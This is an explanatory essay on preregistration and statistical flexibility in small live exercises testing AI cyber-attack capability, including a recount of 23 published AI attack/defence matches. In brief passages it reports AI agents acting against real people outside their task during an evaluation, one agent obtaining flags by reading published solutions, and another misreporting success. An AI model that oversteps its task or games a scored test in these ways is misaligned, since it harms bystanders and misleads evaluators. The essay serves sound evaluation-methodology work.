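# Preregistration and Analysis Flexibility in Small Live Exercises of AI Cyber Capability

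## Live AI cyber exercises and why a few matches are hard to interpret

In a live cyber exercise, attackers and defenders act against each other in real time on a network built or authorised for the purpose. Armed forces, companies and government agencies have long used such exercises to train people. Now that AI models can break into networks on their own, organisers have begun to put AI systems on one side or the other and to treat the results as evidence of what the models can do. That evidence is usually thin because there are only a handful of matches, each expensive and different from the last. A conclusion can therefore depend on decisions that seem administrative, such as whether a match that crashed halfway counts as a loss. Researchers in medicine and psychology responded to the same problem with preregistration, in which they file a time-stamped document stating their hypotheses,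 outcomes, exclusions and analyses before the data exist.

### A match from start to finish

Details vary by organiser, but a match (one complete contest, from reset to final score) usually takes place on a cyber range, a network of machines built for running attacks safely. Staff first reset the range by restoring every machine to a saved state, so that no stolen password or altered firewall rule from the previous match helps the next attacker. They then check that the network's services work and start recording.

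The attacking side, or red team, is an AI model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it as an agent. The agent gets a starting point and an objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes an example from Zero Energy, a range that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used for tests without live defenders. The agent began on one machine with network access but no login for the target's Windows systems, and it had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. Such an objective also suits a live match because a referee can check it in seconds.

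The defending side, or blue team, watches logs and alerts. It can cut a machine off the network, reset a password or block an address, and each move changes the problem the attacker faces. Both sides work under a time limit. At the Russian exercise Standoff in October 2026, human defenders spent eight hours facing hackers who had AI partners, according to *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026).

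The time limit can greatly affect how many runs count as successes. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that one run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but the median run took 15.4 hours. Under an eight-hour limit, at least six of the model's twelve successes would have counted as failures.

The referees score the match when time runs out or the attacker captures the objective. The score may be a yes or no, a count of steps completed, or points with deductions for services that went down. The final record also includes the time of each event, the agent's full transcript, the network logs, the defenders' notes and a list of whatever broke. An analyst later works from this record, which can nearly always be interpreted in more than one way.

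### What undefended ranges leave out

Most public figures on AI hacking come from cyber ranges with no active defenders. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI added that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tooling, and that it does not penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The institute repeated the point in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

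On an undefended range, an attacker faces no penalty for noise, so it can scan every machine, guess thousands of passwords and retry a failed exploit all night. When people are defending the network, each of those actions warns them, and the third or fourth may get the attacker thrown out. A high score on an undefended range is therefore good evidence that a model can find and use weaknesses, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can do so quietly or recover once somebody has noticed.

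Zero Energy closed part of the gap. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, yet GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. The range also ran automated endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. But Zorz notes that it had no security operations centre, the staffed room from which a large organisation watches its network, and no incident response by humans or AI, so nobody was watching during the fifteen hours.

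*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a way to measure a defender's effect by running each scenario twice, first with an AI attacker facing no defender and then with an AI defender on the network. The difference between the two conditions estimates what the defender contributed. The comparison is easy to repeat because both sides are software, but only matches against human professionals can show how an AI attacker fares against them.

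### Why there are so few matches

The range and the people usually cost more than the model. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, while the range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin. A live match also adds people. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the exercise brought AI agents into its training in November 2026, and *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that it drew more than 250 participants from over 40 countries for five days. A match built to measure one AI system needs far fewer people, but it still needs a blue team, referees and engineers for its whole length. The defenders also remember the last attack, even after staff reset the range.

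Scheduling further limits the number of matches. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute explains that AISI often gets only a short window with a model before its release. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of that length would hardly fit into four days one after another. An organiser can run copies of a range in parallel, but a live exercise also needs a blue team, which can't be copied.

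Safety problems can stop evaluations altogether. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people outside their task, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

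### Why the results are noisy

An AI that beats one blue team may not beat another, because defenders differ. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, reports that the US cyber agency CISA got very different results from two red-team engagements, which are simulated attacks on real organisations.

Scenarios differ too. The version of Mythos Preview that completed "The Last Ones" failed on "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems. AISI learned little from this failure about the model's ability to attack industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network.

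Accidental faults can also affect the result. A misconfigured router on Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, an advantage the designers had not intended. AISI found and disclosed the fault. In a live match, a similar fault may favour either side and may go unnoticed until afterwards.

The agent itself is the least intuitive source of noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the variation persisted at "temperature 0", a setting that in theory makes a model's output repeatable. Runs diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

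Those scores are averages over 500 tasks, which hides most of the variation. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so it both succeeded and failed on more than a third of them. A live match is much more like one of those tasks than like the average.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times on a single task, improving a flight-delay predictor. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between pairings. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time, and they estimated that telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. These numbers do not carry over to hacking, which is a different task, but live matches add variation from human opponents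 and so probably need at least as many repetitions.

### What six matches can show

Suppose an organiser runs six matches between an AI red team and a professional blue team, and the AI gains administrator control in four. The organiser would like to announce that the AI beats professional defenders more often than not.

The exercise is meant to estimate the AI's true success rate, which is the share of matches it would win if the organiser could repeat the exercise endlessly under the same conditions. Four wins in six matches gives an estimate of 67%. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated studies. For counts this small, the usual choice is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its lower end is the success rate at which four or more wins in six would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its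 upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. For four wins in six, the interval runs from 22.3% to 95.7%, so the result is consistent both with an attacker that fails three times out of four and with one that nearly always succeeds.

The same calculation gives a sense of scale for other results:

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example, 4 of 6 | 67% | 22.3% to 95.7% |
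| Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", 3 of 10 | 30% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 100% | 73.5% to 100% |
| Invented example, 40 of 60 | 67% | about 53% to 78% |

All four intervals assume that attempts are independent and have the same success rate. If blue teams learn from match to match, that assumption is false, and even the wide interval may be too narrow.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a stated hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the AI has a 50% chance of winning each match. Six matches can then go 64 equally likely ways, and 22 of those include four or more wins, so an AI with no edge would do at least this well about one time in three (p = 22/64, or 0.34). People often misread the p-value as the probability that the result was due to luck.

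By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p falls below 0.05. In a six-match exercise, the AI must win all six to meet that threshold (p = 1/64, or 0.016), since five wins give p = 7/64, or 0.11. An AI with a true win rate of 80% would win all six only about 26% of the time, so the organiser would miss its advantage in the other 74%. The 0.05 threshold exists to keep the opposite error rare, which is a false positive, or announcing an advantage that does not exist.

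It does so only for a confirmatory analysis, one that the organiser fixed before seeing the data. If the organiser notices afterwards that all four intrusions began at the mail server, that is an exploratory finding. It may well be true, and it is a good reason to watch the mail server in the next six matches, but the organiser cannot test it on the same matches that suggested it.

### The garden of forking paths

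Analysts can abuse a small dataset by p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and publishing the one that worked. An honest analyst can produce results that are nearly as misleading. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) points out that even a researcher who runs only one analysis can have a multiple comparisons problem if the details of that analysis depend on the data.

If the AI instead wins five matches out of six, the p-value is 0.11. The analyst reads the record of the one loss and finds that a key server froze for twenty minutes. Nobody can attack a frozen server, so the analyst sensibly excludes the match. That leaves five wins out of five, and the p-value falls to 1/32, or 0.03. The analyst has run only one test and discloses the exclusion in the write-up.

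But if the AI had won all six matches, nobody would have searched the logs for frozen servers. Six wins would therefore have led to the same announcement as five wins and a loss with an excuse. If every long match contains some fault that could serve as an excuse, an AI with no edge produces one of these two records in 7 cases out of 64. The real false positive rate is then 11%, three and a half times the 3% in the write-up. This is also the p-value of the original five wins out of six, so excluding the loss did not strengthen the evidence. If only half of the lost matches offer a usable excuse, the rate is still 6%.

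This is why disclosure alone does not solve the problem. In 2016 the American Statistical Association stated that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing how many analyses the researchers ran, and which. Gelman (2016) agreed but called this insufficient, because a p-value's validity also depends on what the researchers would have done had the data been different. Readers cannot see that, and the analyst may not know it. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, restates the argument in terms of repeated studies. If the quirks of one sample prompted an analyst's choice, the analyst would choose differently with another sample, and each alternative path counts as an additional test with its own chance of a false positive.

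With preregistration, researchers decide how to treat a frozen server before the exercise begins. Medicine adopted the practice first. The United States opened a public registry of clinical trials in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that investigators had not registered before enrolling the first patient. Psychologists took it up in the following decade, when many well-known findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) attributes those failures largely to flexible and often undisclosed choices, which can inflate false positives even when nobody intends misconduct, and argues that experiments with AI agents have the same weakness as well as new ones. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to running their analysis on a model that has not yet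 been released, so that nobody can have tried the analysis on it beforehand.

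## How analysis choices change the result of 23 published matches

Outsiders need the outcome of every match to try a different analysis, but few organisers publish this. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, published a table of all 23 attack/defence matches they ran to test whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending. Both teams in every match were copies of one AI system. The table contains enough information to redo the study's statistics by hand. Depending on a few reasonable analysis choices, the results favour the defenders, the attackers or neither.

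### The matches and the published result

The matches took place on Battlegrounds, a service of the hacking-practice company Hack The Box. Each team defended an identical vulnerable Linux machine and received its administrator password and the other machine's network address. For 15 minutes, each team's red agent attacked the other team's machine while its blue agent looked for weaknesses in its own machine and repaired them. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, inside a scaffold called CAI. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the success rates are poor evidence of what AI can do now.

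The platform awarded points for capturing flags (hidden strings of text that prove how far an attacker got) and up to 200 points for keeping a machine's services running. The researchers based their main comparison on the agents' logs instead. They counted each team's part in a match as one deployment, for a total of 46. For each deployment, they recorded whether the red agent gained initial access, meaning it could log in or run commands on the opposing machine, and whether the blue agent patched at least one weakness.

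Red agents gained access in 13 of 46 deployments (28.3%), and blue agents patched something in 25 (54.3%). By Fisher's exact test, the probability that chance alone would divide these 38 successes between two groups of 46 at least this unevenly is 0.0193. The defenders therefore did significantly better at the usual 0.05 threshold.

But blue agents often broke things while repairing them, for example by changing the settings for remote login. Balassone and colleagues therefore made two stricter comparisons. When they required both a patch and full uptime, the number of successful defences fell to 11 (23.9%) and the p-value rose to 0.81. When they also required that the attacker never got in, the number fell to 7 (15.2%) and the p-value was 0.21. They concluded that the defenders' advantage disappears under realistic conditions, and they presented the study as evidence against the view that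 AI inherently favours attackers.

A high p-value means only that the data could not distinguish the two rates, so these p-values don't establish parity between attackers and defenders. Under the strictest definition, attackers succeeded nearly twice as often as defenders, and the published 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 3.6 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 29.7 in the attackers'. That interval includes parity, but also a large advantage for attackers.

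The researchers state that they finalised their statistical analysis plan before collecting data, but the paper gives no link, date or registry number for it, so readers cannot check its contents. The formal hypothesis compares access with patching, which suggests patching was the primary defensive outcome. The main conclusion depends on the two stricter definitions, and only a dated plan could show whether the researchers chose those before they saw the patching result.

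### Recounting the table

Adding up the table by hand reproduces the published counts and p-values. It also turns up several problems.

According to the text, the matches used 20 different machines, with three repeats. The table lists only 19 names, and four of them (Juggler, Circus, Opera and Illogical) appear twice. This is probably a counting slip rather than a difference in machine versions, because the appendix gives the same weaknesses and attack techniques for both matches on each of the four. The slip matters because these four machines account for the whole difference between attack and defence.

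Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 decisive results to captured flags, but in two of those three, both teams captured a user flag and uptime decided the winner. An attack therefore decided only one match. An analyst who used the platform's winner as the outcome would mostly be measuring uptime.

People also sometimes helped the agents by redirecting those that had lost focus and steering red agents around a faulty networking tool. The table does not mark the matches in which this happened, so nobody outside the team can test whether excluding them would change the result.

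The exploratory findings depend on how the matches are labelled. The researchers report that blue agents detected SQL injection, a way of attacking databases, in four of four deployments. But in the appendix, the standard code for that weakness appears on only one match, and neither blue agent detected anything in it. A separate code for the attack pattern appears on three matches, in which blue agents detected a weakness in four of six deployments. The detection rate is 100%, 0% or 67%, depending on the label. The researchers warn that these categories are small and that they did not correct for multiple tests, yet they still explain the supposed strength against SQL injection by the way language models work.

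### What counts as a successful defence

Patching one weakness is a lenient test of a defender's success, because the machine may have other weaknesses or the attacker may already be inside. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines that blue agents patched.

The strictest definition errs in the other direction, because it gives a blue agent no credit for a machine that nobody broke into unless the agent also patched something and lost no uptime. Under this definition, neither side succeeded on 26 of the 46 machines. If a successful defence meant only that the attacker didn't break in, the defenders would have succeeded on 33 machines (72%) and the attackers on 13. But the blue agent had patched nothing on 16 of those 33 machines, where the attacker seems to have failed on its own.

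The result also depends on how much uptime a successful defence requires. Full uptime means 200 points, so a blue agent that patched its machine but finished with 175 points failed. Lowering the threshold to 160 points would raise the number of successful defences from 11 to 16, more than the 13 successful attacks. Two matches lost uptime even though no blue agent had patched anything and no red agent had gained access, so a faulty patch is not always the cause of lost points.

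### Forty-six results or twenty-three

Fisher's test treats the 46 attacks and 46 defences as 92 independent results. But each attack took place on a machine that somebody was defending, and the two machines in a match were identical. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that their observations are paired, but argue that ignoring the pairing is conservative because a paired analysis could only strengthen a significant finding.

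Their argument holds only when the paired outcomes tend to succeed and fail together. The variance of a difference between two results equals the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. A test that assumes independence therefore overestimates the noise when the covariance is positive, and is indeed conservative, but when the covariance is negative it underestimates the noise and makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

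For access and patching, the correlation is positive but tiny, at about 0.09. Both the attack and the patch succeeded on 8 machines, and neither did on 16. Only the attack succeeded on 5, and only the patch on 17. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, sets aside the 24 machines on which the outcomes agree and treats the other 22 as coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 17 has a p-value of 0.017, barely different from Fisher's 0.019. (Pairing each team's attack with its own defence happens to give the same four counts.)

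Under the strictest definition, the correlation must be negative, because a machine that an attacker has entered cannot count as defended. The split is then 13 to 7. McNemar's test gives p = 0.26, while Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives p = 0.21. Ignoring the pairing therefore made the evidence look slightly stronger here, contrary to the researchers' claim.

Pairing by machine still doesn't account for the connection between the two halves of a match. Both blue agents defended copies of the same machine, so an obvious weakness helped both. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both blue agents patched something or neither did. If their results were unrelated, the expected number of such matches would be about 12. The study therefore contains less information than 46 independent deployments would.

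One remedy is to reduce each match to a single number, patches minus intrusions, which can range from −2 to +2. This difference is positive in ten matches, negative in four and zero in nine, and the total is +12. If attacking and defending were equally hard, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. A sign-flip permutation test therefore computes the total for all 16,384 ways of giving signs to the 14 non-zero differences. In 800 of them, the total is at least as far from zero as 12, so p = 0.049.

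A sign test is simpler because it uses only the direction of each difference, not its size. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur 18% of the time (p = 0.18). The defenders' advantage is therefore either barely significant or clearly not significant, depending on whether a match in which both blue agents succeeded counts for more than a match in which only one did.

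### The machines that appeared twice

On the 15 machines that came up only once, red agents gained access in 11 of 30 deployments and blue agents patched something in 11 of 30. The entire difference between attack and defence came from the four repeated machines, which had 14 patches and 2 intrusions in 16 deployments.

The defenders' advantage is no longer statistically significant if an analyst keeps only one match per machine. Keeping the first match on each machine leaves 19 matches, with 13 intrusions and 18 patches in 38 deployments. Fisher's test gives p = 0.35, and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.37. Keeping the second match on each repeated machine instead leaves 11 intrusions and 18 patches, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.16.

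In the last three matches, which were all repeats, blue agents patched all six machines and red agents got into none. If the researchers had stopped after 20 matches, Fisher's test would have given p = 0.25 rather than 0.019. Nothing suggests that they chose when to stop based on the result, and they had an outside reason to stop, since Hack The Box closed Battlegrounds in June 2025.

Whether to keep the repeats depends on what the study is meant to estimate. The researchers report that the platform drew machines at random from its pool, so an analyst who wants the average success rate over that pool should keep the repeats. The researchers, however, are asking about attack and defence in general. Four successful patches on Illogical are good evidence that these agents can patch Illogical, but they add little evidence about how the agents would do on a machine they have never seen.

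A compromise is to keep all 23 matches but add up the differences for each machine and flip signs by machine, so that Illogical, which was used in two matches, counts as one result of +4 rather than two independent results of +2. This gives a p-value of 0.13.

### Twenty-one analyses of the same matches

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of analysis choices and reports all the results, to show how far a conclusion depends on those choices. The table shows such an analysis of the 23 matches, with three definitions of a successful defence and seven ways of selecting and testing the data. Each cell contains a two-sided p-value for the difference between attack and defence.

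| Matches and test | Patched something | Patched, full uptime | Patched, full uptime, no intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23, Fisher's test | **0.019** | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| All 23, McNemar's test by machine defended | **0.017** | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| All 23, sign-flip test by match | **0.049** | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| All 23, sign test by match | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| All 23, sign-flip test by machine name | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
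| First match per machine, Fisher's test | 0.35 | 0.30 | **0.026** |
| First match per machine, sign-flip test by match | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Defence is ahead in every row of the "patched something" column, and attack is ahead in every row of the other two. Four of the 21 p-values are below 0.05 before correcting for multiple comparisons. Three of these favour the defenders. The fourth, 0.026, favours the attackers and comes from counting first matches only, where red agents gained access in 13 of 38 deployments and blue agents achieved a complete defence in 4. An analyst could therefore have reported a significant advantage for either side using a standard test and a plausible selection rule.

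A plain table soon becomes too large as the number of choices grows. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) instead plot the estimates from all the analyses in order of size, with marks beneath each point to identify the choices behind it. This specification curve shows whether, for example, all the large estimates come from one exclusion rule. Their method can also test all the results jointly by repeatedly shuffling or resampling the data and checking how often chance produces a curve as extreme as the observed one.

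The 21 analyses share the same data and some are better than others, so the four-in-21 figure doesn't measure how likely the effect is to be real. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. Five choices with two options each produce 32 analyses. If one option is clearly better for each choice, only one of the 32 analyses, about 3%, uses the better option every time, and an average over the whole set is close to meaningless.

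They recommend asking, for each choice, whether the options are interchangeable, one is better on principle, or nobody can yet tell. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis. They distinguish options that a researcher could defend individually from equivalent options, which measure the same thing well enough to stand in for each other. They also advise checking whole combinations of choices, since two sensible choices may not make sense together.

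By these standards, the table's three columns do not belong in one multiverse analysis because they measure different things. Repairing a weakness is not the same as keeping an attacker out of a working machine. The first column is the weakest basis for a claim about which side AI favours, because it counts defenders as successful even when attackers entered their machines. The third is closer to what a defender wants, although it counts an untouched machine as a failure.

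Tests that treat the 46 deployments as independent are harder to justify than tests that account for the match. Both Fisher's test and McNemar's test have this problem, because McNemar's pairs attack with defence but still treats the two machines in a match as unrelated. The sign test is valid but discards information. Whether the match or the machine should be the unit of analysis depends on the intended claim, and the machine is the better unit for a general claim about AI.

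That leaves the fifth row, with p-values of 0.13, 0.86 and 0.38. On this reading, 23 matches were too few to show either that one side had an advantage or that the two were equal. But anyone who picks a row now has already seen all the p-values, so even good reasons for preferring the fifth row carry less weight than they would have in a plan written before the first match.

Fixing one analysis path in advance does not make the result robust, however. *Preregistration and Researcher Degrees of Freedom*, a post on the blog An Accounting and Data Science Nerd's Corner, describes a field experiment on carbon labels in a student canteen. Its six researchers had preregistered the experiment but had to improvise when record numbers of diners led the operator to change menus at the last minute. Afterwards they drew specification curves for their two main hypotheses. The registered estimate for the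 first was typical of the alternatives, but the one for the second lay in the tail and was much smaller than most. Preregistration had prevented the researchers from choosing a flattering analysis, but it could not guarantee that the registered analysis was representative. Short and colleagues therefore recommend registering the multiverse itself, including the reasons for admitting or rejecting each option.

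### Two identical teams should tie

Both teams ran the same model and scaffold, so neither should win more often in the long run, and the "winner" column can be used to test the set-up. Team 2 won 9 of the 11 decisive matches (two-sided p = 0.065). The imbalance is clearer in uptime, where the teams' scores differed in 12 matches and Team 2 scored higher in 11 of them (two-sided p = 0.006). Team 1's agents also processed 36% more input text over the study. These checks are exploratory because the pattern in the table prompted them, but they justify looking for a fault in the set-up.

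Balassone and colleagues report that they did not randomise or counterbalance the order of the agents or their settings. The cause could therefore be a lasting difference between the two positions, perhaps in the network connection, the order in which the teams started or the help people gave. The published data are not enough to identify the cause.

An advantage for one position has a limited effect on the comparison of access with patching, because each team contributed 23 attacks and 23 defences. It matters more for the stricter definitions, which depend on uptime. Team 2 produced 7 of the 11 defences with full uptime, and Team 1 produced the other 4.

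The same advantage would be far more harmful in a contest between different models. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes 20-minute matches between different models, run with the same CAI scaffold on ten machines per pairing. If one position were better and each model always played from the same one, the advantage would be indistinguishable from superior skill. An organiser can guard against this by assigning positions at random or swapping them halfway, and can measure the advantage by first running a few matches between identical copies of a model.

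### How quickly false positives accumulate

Measuring how often flexible analysis leads to a false claim requires knowing the true effect. Nobody knows the agents' true success rates in the 23 matches, but a simulation's programmer can set the effect to zero. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn ran the best-known simulation of this kind in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). For each scenario, they generated 15,000 sets of random data, usually with two groups of 20 observations drawn from the same distribution. Their simulated researcher tried several analyses and reported a finding if any of them gave p < 0.05.

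The right-hand column below gives their false positive rates. The middle column suggests a comparable choice in a live exercise.

| Freedom in the simulation | Comparable choice in a live exercise | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test either of two related outcomes, or their average | Score by access, by steps completed or by both | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | Schedule more matches after a disappointing result | 7.7% |
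| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | Adjust for the blue team's experience | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or test for a trend across all three | Run three models and leave one out of the report | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and added data | | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, added data and adjustment | | 30.9% |
| All four freedoms | | 60.7% |

A researcher could defend any one of the four freedoms, but together they raise the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to 61%. A stricter threshold does not solve the problem, since 21.5% of the simulated studies with all four freedoms still reached p < 0.01.

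Repeated checking raises the false positive rate even without the other freedoms. In a further simulation, the researcher began with 10 observations per group, ran a test after adding each new observation per group, and stopped when the result was significant or each group had 50 observations. The false positive rate was 22%. An organiser who looks at the score after every match and ends the exercise when the result seems clear does much the same thing.

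Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment with 20 students to show that real data offer the same opportunities. Some listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles and others to an instrumental track. After adjusting for fathers' ages, the researchers found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, based on their dates of birth (p = 0.040). The song could not have caused this difference, even though the data were real and the test was legitimate.

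The simulated percentages do not transfer directly to a cyber exercise. Simmons and colleagues used continuous measurements and larger samples, whereas a test on a handful of wins and losses often has a false positive rate well below 5% to begin with. In the six-match example, where only six wins out of six is significant, the rate is 1.6%. But the simulation left out several choices that are widely available in a live exercise, including excluding observations and deciding afterwards that the early ones were only a pilot.

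## Defining success and the scoring before the exercise

The 23 matches could favour either side because "better at defending" had several reasonable meanings. "The AI can break into defended networks" is just as vague. It doesn't specify which AI, defenders or network, and "break into" could mean reading one password or controlling every machine. Before the first match, the organiser has to replace this sentence with an exact quantity that the matches can estimate, which statisticians call an estimand.

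### From a claim to an estimand

Drug regulators formalised the idea of an estimand in November 2019, in the guideline ICH E9(R1). *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, lists an estimand's five parts: the population, the treatments under comparison, the endpoint (the outcome measured on each patient), the summary measure and the handling of intercurrent events. Intercurrent events occur during the trial and affect whether or how the outcome can be interpreted. According to *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands*, when researchers leave these parts unstated, readers have to infer from the methods what the result describes and may get it wrong. Estimands are not yet standard even in medicine, since the experts behind the 2025 CONSORT guideline could not agree to include them.

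The five parts carry over to a live exercise:

| Part | Question for the organiser | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Which AI system, with what budget and help? | One dated model version in one scaffold release, with 100 million tokens and no human hints |
| Population | Which defenders, on which network? | Four-person professional blue teams on a freshly reset office network of 20 machines |
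| Endpoint | What event, within what time? | Domain administrator rights within eight hours |
| Summary | Compared with what? | Share of matches won, minus the share won on the same network with no defenders |
| Intercurrent events | How do crashes, refusals and rule breaches count? | By rules fixed before the first match |

(A token is a fragment of text, the unit in which developers measure a model's work. A domain administrator controls every account and machine in a Windows network.)

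When an AI attacker is tested, the treatment includes its scaffold, tools and operator as well as the model. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, which covers internet-delivered therapy, similarly calls it a mistake to equate the treatment with the software, because patients also receive support, instructions and sometimes medication. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the agent sometimes paused during long sessions and the operator typed "continue". Even this small amount of help is part of the treatment, because an agent that stalls without it is a different system from one that is prompted to go on. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends pinning the model version, so that a vendor's update doesn't change the treatment halfway through.

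The budget can determine the result. AISI's researchers said that removing their token cap would push success rates too high for one of their capability measures to work, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The budget also includes the number of attempts. A system that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting results both per run and cumulatively over several runs, because real attackers and testers can try again. But a failed attempt against a live blue team warns the defenders, so the 66% figure would probably be too high.

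The comparison needs the same care. One defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was an AI agent on a database server in a 30-machine network, and the results table lists it as protecting 33% of the flags. But the attacker captured 20 of the 30 flags both with this defender and with no defender, so the 33% is the share that the attacker missed anyway. A claim that an AI matches professional attackers would instead need a comparison with human attackers on the same network.

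Even a precise estimand covers only the conditions it specifies. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that capability is inferred from a test score rather than measured directly, and that this inference rests on assumptions evaluators often leave unstated. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that a chain of inferences can still fail, even if each quantity in it is precise, when nobody has shown that one quantity predicts the next. Success on one 20-machine network is evidence about hospitals only if someone can show why hospital networks and their defenders would behave similarly.

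### From first foothold to undetected success

The endpoint is usually the hardest part to settle, because an intrusion has several stages and each supports a different claim.

| Outcome | Possible test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| First foothold | The agent runs a command on a machine inside the network | The AI can get past the outer defences |
| Higher privileges | It runs a command as that machine's administrator | It can take full control of a machine it has entered |
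| Movement to other machines | It runs a command on a second machine, reached through the first | It can turn one weak point into a wider intrusion |
| Objective reached | It retrieves a planted file or becomes domain administrator | It can do the harm that the scenario represents |
| Objective reached undetected | It does so before the blue team reports the intrusion | It can do that harm without this blue team noticing in time |

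The phrase "break into defended networks" fits the first row, but most readers will imagine the fourth. An organiser who plans to make the broad claim should therefore choose the objective as the primary outcome, the one result that decides whether the claim holds, and report the earlier stages as supporting detail.

Other lists divide the stages differently. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, uses seven, including reconnaissance and credential theft. A longer list shows more clearly where an attacker got stuck, but it also gives an analyst more places to set the threshold for success after the exercise.

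Attackers don't always pass through the stages in order. On one small network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the agent entered a web server as an ordinary user and found login keys there. It used them to reach the databases, where a default password gave it administrator rights, so it had moved to other machines before gaining higher privileges. The simplest rule is to record the furthest stage reached, even if the attacker skipped an earlier one.

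Definitions also need to cover every possible result. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 matches in which AI attackers imitated five known hacking groups against AI defenders. They counted a match as a compromise if the attacker gained domain-level privileges or took three or more machines, and as defended if the attacker took at most one. Neither definition covers an attacker that takes two machines without domain-level privileges, which happened twice. On an office network, they gave the win to an attacker that took only the two firewalls. On a military network, they gave the win to the defender, explaining in a footnote that the breach came after the defender's session had ended. Both decisions are defensible, but they also preserved the clean headline result that attackers won every match on the office network and none on the military network.

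A referee also should not credit an attacker with somebody else's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used progress a different model had made earlier on the same target. Some ranges include traces of an earlier intrusion as part of the scenario. If the rules let the attacker use them, the foothold supports only the narrower claim that the AI can exploit a network somebody has already broken into.

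### Evidence, time limits, detection and uptime

An agent's own log is weak evidence of success because agents misread what they see. In a test on a university network, one agent received "200 OK", the standard code for a successful web request, and reported that default passwords had worked. But the server had sent the agent back to the login page.

A captured flag is better evidence, but it proves only that the agent has the flag, not how it got it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one agent submitted 19 of 27 flags on a commercial practice network, but the researchers later found that it had been reading published solutions and could verify only 14 of the flags. An organiser can prevent this by generating new flags at every reset and having a referee check the network logs to see how the agent reached each one.

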